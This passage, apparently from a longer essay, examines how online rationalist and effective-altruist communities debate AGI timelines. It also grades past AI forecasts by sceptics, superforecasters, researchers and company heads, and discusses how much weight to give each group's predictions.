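Criticism can also work against short timelines. In April 2022, after a week of striking research papers, a member of LessWrong published *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). The author thought there was a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years, and wanted the leaders of effective altruism to switch to urgent public campaigning. The author also offered $1,000 to anyone who found a new flaw in the post's argument about the danger of AI.

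By 10 April the author had withdrawn the call and described the post as "rash and ill-conceived". One reader, who spent time with some of the movement's leaders, had pointed out that the post contained no plan, and feared that the movement would use up its influence and perhaps its ability to think carefully. Another expected that a successful alarm would lead governments to rush out badly designed policies. The author replied to both by announcing the retraction, and a commenter praised the decision, saying that retracting is hard even when it is right.

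The author retracted only the call to action and still stood by the probabilities for AGI, but had apparently made them more cautious during the discussion. A commenter had quoted an earlier version, which said it was "quite likely" that AGI was two to five years away.

Some readers disputed the forecast itself. One gave AGI within ten years less than a 10% chance and cited the first AI Impacts survey. Someone replied that they had upvoted this comment for publicly disagreeing, though they didn't share its conclusion. Another member's offer to bet against people with short timelines, posted on 9 April, reached 198 points. These upvotes are evidence that the community doesn't punish doubt.

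The discussion also shows how a cascade might start. When a commenter asked for the evidence, the author called it "a bit of an infohazard" (information that could be dangerous to spread) and only hinted at it. The author told readers who couldn't judge the papers not to change their views much, except in response to how many other people agreed. Anyone who followed this advice would have been counting announcements without seeing the evidence, like the people in Bikhchandani and colleagues' model. A reader objected that if timelines were so short, the whole movement would have to change its strategy, so everyone needed to know the evidence.

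Three years later, a commenter wrote that the post had been right and the pushback wrong. They also wrote that ChatGPT came out a month after the retraction, but the gap was more than seven months. Even if the forecast turns out to be right, the readers who asked for a plan had a good point, because an early warning is of little use if nobody knows how to respond.

### The argument of May 2026

By 2026, some people thought the sceptics had lost the argument. In May 2026, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that anyone who expects AGI to take a very long time now has the burden of proof. It relied on METR's time horizons and especially on AI companies' revenue. It gave less weight to FRI's survey of economists, who the author thought hadn't considered the question much.

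Bouchard wrote the longest replies. She cited several critics of METR's graph and argued that we can't infer from revenue whether AGI is coming. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. Six more years at that rate would take it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the world's economic output. The trend has to end at some point, and she said a forecaster therefore needs to explain what drives it.

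A defender answered that he wasn't extending the trend indefinitely. He thought language models become more like AGI as they become more useful, and that revenue measures how useful they are. Another commenter estimated that AI could replace all knowledge work at about $6 trillion in annual revenue, far below the absurd figure. Bouchard replied that this still assumes what sceptics dispute, since a company could earn a great deal from narrow AI. The two sides understood each other but disagreed about what revenue measures.

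Readers corrected her on details again. She had said that buying the stocks that rose most over the last three years doesn't work, but a commenter pointed out that, according to the page she had linked to, the strategy made moderate profits at first. She clarified that she meant only that stocks don't keep rising by the same amount. She also said she wasn't sure that FutureTech, a research group at MIT, had ever published a peer-reviewed paper. A reader listed its publications, including work in *Science*. After looking for a few more minutes, she wrote that she still wasn't sure what the group published.

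The thread was less friendly in other places. One commenter asked her whether she had used a leading AI model recently, though nothing indicated that she hadn't. Another said she had long had a "soldier mindset" on the subject, meaning that she defended a position instead of looking for the truth, and doubted that she was arguing in good faith. Apparently the same person wrote in a follow-up that they didn't mind the downvotes, which suggests that other readers disapproved. Bouchard's opening reply had 15 points.

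One reader gave sceptics credit for mostly having changed their minds, "or at least" for claiming that they had never believed in long timelines, which the reader thought less noble. On this description, a sceptic who really has held moderate views all along would seem to be making an excuse when she says so.

The strongest evidence of lost standing is a note Bouchard added to one of her comments on 14 May, in which she wrote that the Forum's team had limited her ability to reply, so she could not continue the discussion there. Later in the thread, she asked anyone who wanted to bet with her to use email or Substack, because she probably wouldn't see Forum messages. Her note doesn't give the team's reason. A moderator may have acted on her conduct, or the site may limit anyone whose comments collect enough downvotes. If the limit came from votes, readers who downvote views they disagree with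 could stop a critic from answering, even if nobody meant to silence her.

### What votes measure, and who is missing

A reader may upvote a comment because it is well argued or because she agrees with it. In the 2022 thread, many people upvoted a reply telling the sceptic that the AI Impacts survey was out of date and that a new one would surely show earlier dates. When AI Impacts published its next survey, the date for HLMI had hardly moved, and a commenter who had also upvoted the reply returned to say it was mostly wrong.

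A point total also doesn't show how much voters disagreed. If every vote counted equally, 15 points could mean 15 votes in favour and none against, or 60 in favour and 45 against. The 286 points for titotal's critique of short timelines show that many readers valued it, but some may have been sceptics who liked its conclusion.

These threads are also a poor sample of criticism. They are well known because they were long or heated, or because participants wrote about them afterwards. Most were on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the rest were on LessWrong. The critics whose experience would matter most may have left after one bad exchange, or read a few threads and decided not to post. A community that drove away most of its critics could still have excellent discussions with the few who stayed.

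A fairer study would collect every post from one year that predicts a date for AGI and have outside judges rate each post's quality with the date hidden. If posts with late dates received fewer votes and more personal attacks than equally good posts with early ones, that would be good evidence of bias. The researchers would also need to ask people who had stopped posting why they stopped.

### How critics treat people who expect AGI soon

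Sceptics can also dismiss people instead of answering them, but some of the criticism Bouchard cited in 2026 was about evidence. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis examined how METR made its graph and concluded that using it to predict what future AI can do is misguided. Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, went further and said the graph should not change anyone's mind at all. Witkin's criticism is harsh, but METR can answer it by defending its methods.

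Other criticism is about the kind of people who believe in near-term AGI. One reason Bouchard gave for doubt in April 2025 was that talk of AGI sounds "way too millennialist", like the belief of some religious groups that the world is about to be transformed. In 2026 she described extending a trend without explaining its cause as mysticism. The cognitive science researcher wrote that arguments for AGI within three to five years often depend on speculation based mainly on science fiction.

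The comparison with religion is partly fair. People have often wrongly expected the end of the world, so a community might come to believe that a transformation is near whether or not the evidence supports it. That is a good reason to give less weight to the number of believers, but not to reject METR's measurements, which would be the same if nobody found them exciting. The comparison also makes it easy to stop listening. A sceptic who treats every early date for AGI as a sign of faith will grow more confident each time someone gives one, just as members of Nguyen's echo chambers treat disagreement as support for their beliefs.

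The charge of hype has a similar weakness, since it doesn't easily fit people like Kokotajlo who have left the companies. The May 2026 post argued that hype is a more convincing explanation for share prices and investment than for what customers pay to use AI every day. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that AI is useless, though customers can get good value from a system that will never become AGI.

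Press coverage can mix the two kinds of criticism. Scientific American's article on the AI Impacts survey reported the group's funding alongside researchers' objections to the questions. Readers may reasonably want to know about the funding, but it isn't evidence of a mistake in the survey.

Bouchard has also harshly criticized whole communities. In a November 2025 discussion of how well different groups reason, she gave LessWrong an F, "expelled from school", and gave effective altruism an F for its thinking about AGI. She said, among other reasons, that some members openly mocked leading AI experts and that someone with a prominent role had answered a critical essay without reading it. The person she was talking to, who has published about ten papers related to AI, gave the Forum an A− but agreed that her examples showed bad practice. He disputed her claim that the community ignores the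 possibility that current methods won't reach AGI, and pointed her to several interviews. She thanked him after finding that Kokotajlo had discussed the question at some length in one of them, but she still thought Kokotajlo's arguments were "incredibly hand-wavy".

The sceptic in the 2022 thread had argued partly from never having met anyone outside effective altruism who seriously believed that superintelligent computers could take over the world within decades. Schmidt's "everyone I know" is the same kind of evidence, used for the opposite view. A reader replied with a list of prominent people who had warned about AI, including Bill Gates. The sceptic admitted that personal acquaintances were "absolutely not the best reference class", but pointed out that most of the people on the list had never given particularly short timelines. The reader checked and agreed that this was true of Gates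 and some of the others.

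## Whose judgement deserves weight, given the record so far?

Nobody can yet check whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But the people who give these dates have also made smaller predictions about AI, and enough of those can now be checked to show in which direction each group erred. Sceptics, researchers and superforecasters mostly underestimated how well AI would do in tests, while company heads mostly expected it to take over people's work too soon.

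### Forecasts that were too slow

In April 2025, Bouchard cited AI's near-zero scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where ordinary people average about 60%, as a sign of slow progress. By July 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, had verified a top AI score of 92.5%. A reader who argued with her at the time suggested that models might work out such puzzles within a generation or two and then jump to very high scores, which is roughly what happened.

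Bouchard hadn't predicted that the scores would stay low. She wrote in the same discussion that high scores would show incremental progress towards AGI, and that even 100% wouldn't show that a system was AGI. Her forecast that there will be no AGI on 1 January 2030 is still open. But she had also said that low scores over the next several years would show slow progress, so by her own test progress has not been slow.

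Professional forecasters did no better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the first 38 questions to come due from its 2022 tournament. Some were about how AI would do in three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

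| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same improvement in language models produced all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying the ratios as if the outcomes were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which overstates the evidence.

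By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So they didn't underestimate technological progress in general. Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

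An earlier experiment had found the same weakness. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd did best, while a group of superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

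Published AI researchers have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by about 2027. In 2023, when AI may already have been able to do this, they revised their estimate to 2025.

LEAP's panel repeated the mistake in late 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the best score any AI would reach on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

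A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the number AI could already solve. The forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems out of 15. That was certainly too low, but a difference of three problems is too small to show very precisely how far behind the experts were.

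In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. When the survey opened, the figure was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. FRI reports that METR measured a new Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, so most of the progress the panel expected in eight months had happened in under three weeks.

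### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that grades prominent predictions. By 4 September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts, and only one had come true. That was a prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about AI's dangers, who had bet Paul Christiano that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The four misses were:

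- Geoffrey Hinton's claim in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them
- Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code

The site chooses the loudest predictions, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The rate also depends on the site's scoring rules, which count Hinton's forecast as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is good evidence against his advice about training, but it doesn't show whether AI reads scans better than radiologists do.

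In March 2025, Amodei gave his prediction six months to come true. It was clearly wrong if he meant all the world's code, and looks better, though still late, if he meant only his own company's. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product said AI now wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic later gave a lower figure, more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Both figures come from a company that sells the tool, and neither covers code written elsewhere. A high share of the code also doesn't mean a high share of the work, because people may still decide what to build and check the result.

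Musk's dates for AGI have moved back as each one approached. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* reports that he first said 2025, then 2026, and then, at Davos in 2026, "by year-end", if his company xAI could build enough infrastructure. A forecast that always stays about a year away gives us very little information. By contrast, the ESPAI respondents' date for HLMI has come closer with every survey.

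The authors of *AI 2027* have graded themselves. In February 2026 they estimated that progress had reached about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later put it nearer 75%. If progress continued at those speeds, an event that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take about 37 months or 32 months instead:

24 / 0.65 ≈ 37

24 / 0.75 = 32

That is a delay of roughly a year, which is small compared with the decades between their forecasts and those of many researchers. But the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, so a small shortfall early on could lead to a much longer delay later.

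The assessment changed again in November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR's estimates for Anthropic are right, AI is already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. This result covers one quantity at one company, while the earlier grades covered progress more broadly. METR also thought the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and near the bottom of that range the five-month lead could disappear.

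Company heads look better in Todd's assessment than in the ledger. He thinks anyone who took their predictions for six months' time and allowed six to 18 months would have done pretty well. The two verdicts are compatible, because a forecast that comes true a year late is a miss in the ledger but only a little too optimistic in Todd's view. Todd has an interest in this conclusion, since readers had accused him of repeating company hype in his own article, though he also says his forecasts from March 2025 were too slow. His rule is less comforting over longer periods, because the same threefold delay that turns six months into 18 would turn five years into 15, which is too long for AGI to count as near.

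### Why test results don't settle the date

AI's test scores rose faster than forecasters expected, but workplaces adopted AI more slowly than company heads expected. Observer describes both trends in AI agents. They became very good at coding and research, but the agent-based web browsers from OpenAI and Perplexity struggled to attract users, and a shopping feature that OpenAI tried with Walmart did poorly. Such products may be unpopular because the AI isn't reliable enough, which would count against near-term AGI, or only because people prefer to shop as they did before.

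A rising score is evidence about AGI only if the test measures something that AGI needs. Bouchard gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which improved enormously in a few years without becoming more general. The comparison is a little unfair, because today's language models can do far more than play one game. But companies know which tests people watch, and a model can improve more on those tests than at ordinary work.

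Even a test that measures the right thing leaves the date uncertain. Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster expects AI to pass a hard test in 2030 and AGI to arrive in 2050. AI passes the test in 2027. She could revise her date for AGI in at least two ways:

- If she was wrong only about the test, the remaining 20 years of work still lie ahead, and she should say 2047.
- If everything is moving four times as fast as she thought, the remaining 20 years will take five, and she should say 2032.

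She made the same mistake about the test in both cases, but the new dates are 15 years apart. People who expect AGI soon tend to interpret benchmark surprises in the second way and sceptics in the first, so the two groups can disagree almost as much after seeing the same surprises as they did before.

FRI compared its tournament forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. This finding concerns risk rather than AGI dates, and many of the resolved questions were about other subjects, such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Still, it suggests that accuracy about last year's test scores may not carry over to forecasts about the 2040s.

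### Do experts predict differently from everyone else?

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions about when AI would match people, and reported that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. This well-known result seemed to show that expertise makes no difference, in which case a researcher's predicted date would deserve no more weight than a non-expert's.

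The finding came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. The column labelled "expert authority" recorded one way of reaching a prediction, which covered both experts who gave no reasons beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. It applied to 62 predictions, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had attributed to experts, and the other 33 matched their number for non-experts.

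The two groups were therefore badly mixed. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

Armstrong then divided the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
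| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are very sparse, as Armstrong said, but AGI researchers seem closer to futurists than to other AI researchers. This fits the surveys, where people who sought out the subject of AGI gave earlier dates than experts who hadn't.

The correction removes a reason for thinking that experts know nothing special, but it doesn't show that they are more accurate. AGI researchers could give earlier dates because they understand the subject better, or because people who expect AGI soon become AGI researchers.

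### When a minority of experts gives a warning

80,000 Hours holds that nobody is fully expert in when AGI will arrive. Company heads, published researchers and superforecasters each have a different weakness, so it gives some weight to every group. It concludes that expert opinion can neither confirm nor rule out AGI before 2030.

It then argues that a divided field is still a reason to act. If 30% of experts say your aeroplane will explode and 70% say it won't, the lack of consensus doesn't justify ignoring the warning.

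The analogy works because missing a flight is minor compared with an explosion. If you suspected that most of the 30% were nervous flyers and cut your estimate of the danger from 30% to 3%, you still wouldn't board. The same reasoning supports modest preparations for near-term AGI even if the people predicting it are badly biased. It is much less helpful when either choice means giving up a lot, as when a student considers abandoning a medical degree to work on AI. The student needs to know whether the probability is 3% or 30%.

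The analogy is also about what to do rather than what to believe, since a passenger who gets off the plane may still think it will probably land safely. The argument therefore supports the possibility claim but is not evidence that most experts expect AGI soon.

### Looking for a reason to prefer the early dates

Bouchard challenges her opponents to give a principled reason for believing the early guesses over the later ones. They have offered three main reasons.

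One argument for trusting company insiders is that they have better information. A defender of Todd's article compared asking them about AI with asking the car industry how fast cars will be in five years. A critic replied that the car industry would have an incentive to exaggerate too, and another critic preferred to ask ordinary staff off the record. Todd found that company heads were the closest to being right, which is some evidence that insiders know more. But when a technology advances faster than most people expected, whoever had the highest expectations will look best, whether or not they knew anything. It would be stronger evidence if company heads had also predicted which abilities would lag.

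Bouchard's side also accused the defenders of applying their standards unevenly. Todd had given researchers' AGI forecasts little weight because studying AI is a different skill from forecasting, yet his article opened with forecasts from company heads, who aren't trained forecasters either. Todd replied that he was critical of the company heads' forecasts too and that his argument didn't depend on them.

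A similar exchange concerned OpenAI's revenue projection for 2029, reportedly $100–120 billion, which seemed low for a company that expected to have AGI by then. Todd suggested that investors might not believe a higher figure. A critic asked whether OpenAI was telling the truth when it said AGI was near and lying when it projected such modest revenue. The question was fair, because a defender who can explain away either kind of statement isn't learning from either. However, Anthropic had projected $34.5 billion for 2027, and by May 2026 its revenue was already running at about $30 billion a year. Modest revenue projections were therefore weaker evidence against short timelines than they appeared.

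The second reason is that the ESPAI answers about tasks and occupations are inconsistent. One of Bouchard's readers called this a principled reason to listen to people who have worked hard to make their views coherent. Bouchard agreed that the gap was strange, but thought it should make everyone doubt all AGI forecasts. The reader's principle doesn't favour early dates. He applied it to sceptics as well as enthusiasts, and Erdil's longer timeline is at least as carefully reasoned as most short ones.

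The third reason is that the superforecasters Bouchard cited answered in 2022, before ChatGPT. Those in FRI's tournament gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance only by 2081. This was a good objection when she posted, and newer answers partly support it. LEAP's superforecasters, using a different definition, now give dates decades earlier, though typically still in the 2040s. The objection shows that Bouchard's numbers were out of date, but it doesn't show that the minority was right.

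Some people with short timelines argue more generally that a good model of how AGI would work is better than any number of opinions. One commenter on LessWrong would rather have a single prediction from an expert with detailed models of several paths to AGI than the predictions of every forecaster without such models. FRI's results support part of this, since experts did better than superforecasters on AI. But they don't support relying on one person, because the median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

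In *broad timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor gives about a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, and says that deferring to other experts doesn't lengthen this timeline much. If those experts would say 10%, and deferring to them moves the contributor's estimate by no more than five percentage points, then their opinion gets at most one eighth of the weight. That may be reasonable for someone who has studied the subject closely. A reader who hasn't can base the same confidence on the contributor's research only if she has a reason to trust it above everyone else's.

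The contributor also argues that work aimed at short timelines achieves more for the same effort, partly because fewer people are doing it and partly because it's easier to plan for a world that has changed less. Like the aeroplane example, this argument supports preparing for early AGI but isn't evidence that AGI will come early.

Bouchard doesn't defer to the groups she recommends. She puts the chance of AGI before 2033 at significantly less than 0.1%. The superforecasters of 2022 gave it a 1% chance by 2030, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI an average chance of 18.3% within ten years. Her figure is close only to the median researcher's answer of 0% to the question about occupations. She calls her number as unrigorous as anyone else's and bases it mainly on how slowly science usually turns into working technology. But if all AGI forecasts are guesses, that is a reason to avoid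 both very high probabilities and those very close to zero.

### Are rough guesses worth using?

Even if the forecasts are as weak as Bouchard says, we can't avoid guessing by ignoring them, as Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ. Someone's guess about how much time is left will shape how quickly a government regulates AI, even if nobody writes that guess down. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

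She adds that even an unreliable guess can disprove a claim about what experts think. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction. If thousands of researchers put the chance of extinction at 5%, that claim is false, even if 5% is the wrong number.

Grace would use the forecasts as rough estimates, and often as a reason to study the question more carefully rather than to act on the exact figures. She doesn't claim that they are reliable. Bouchard could accept most of this modest defence, but it doesn't help readers choose between a group that says 2030 and a group that says 2050.

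### How much weight to give each group

Suppose that one group of experts gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2032 and another gives 60%. A reader with no view of her own could take a weighted average. If w is the weight she gives the second group, her probability is:

P = (1 − w) × 20% + w × 60%

If she gives the second group a quarter of the weight, she gets 15% + 15% = 30%.

She then learns that the members of the second group joined it because they already expected AGI soon. That makes their agreement less informative, so she cuts their weight to a tenth, and her probability falls to 24%. If she learns instead that they have been testing systems that the first group hasn't seen, she might raise their weight to a half, which would bring her probability to 40%.

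| Weight on the second group | Possible reason | Chance of AGI by 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Selection fully explains its view | 20% |
| 1/10 | Selection explains most of it | 24% |
| 1/4 | Her starting point | 30% |
| 1/2 | It has useful private information | 40% |
| 3/4 | It knows far more than the first group | 50% |

However she weights the two groups, her estimate will fall between 20% and 60%. To give 1%, she would have to reject both groups and rely on her own argument about the technology.

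Company staff are probably both selected and better informed, so the two adjustments pull in opposite directions. One way to separate them is to ask what the second group believed before it saw anything private. Suppose its members gave 40% when they joined and give 60% now. In odds, they have moved from 2 to 3 up to 3 to 2, so what they saw multiplied their odds by 2.25. If the reader trusts them to have judged that evidence well, and the first group hasn't seen it, she can apply the same factor to the first group's odds of 1 to 4:

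0.25 × 2.25 = 0.5625

These odds correspond to a probability of 36%. If the members had already said 60% when they joined, the factor would be 1 and she should stay at 20%. If they had said 70%, their private information would have made them less confident, and the same calculation would give about 14%, even though they still sound far more optimistic than everyone else.

Very little of this information exists for real AI companies. But the example shows why working at a company isn't enough to establish that insiders are well informed or that they are biased. The weight their views deserve depends on how much they changed their minds after they arrived.

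The weights should also change as predictions come due, though a single result changes them less than people might expect. If 2032 ends without AGI, an outcome the first group gave 80% and the second 40%, the evidence favours the first group by only two to one. A reader who started with a quarter of the weight on the second group should then lower it from a quarter to a seventh. If AGI arrives by then, she should raise it to a half. One miss does little to discredit a 60% forecast, which is why critics complain that such forecasts are hard to refute.

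Short-term questions could show sooner how much weight each group's judgement deserves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. To help a reader weigh two groups against each other, these tournaments would need to include questions about AI doing whole jobs as well as passing tests, because the people who did best on one kind have often done badly on the other. More of FRI's tournament questions will come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.
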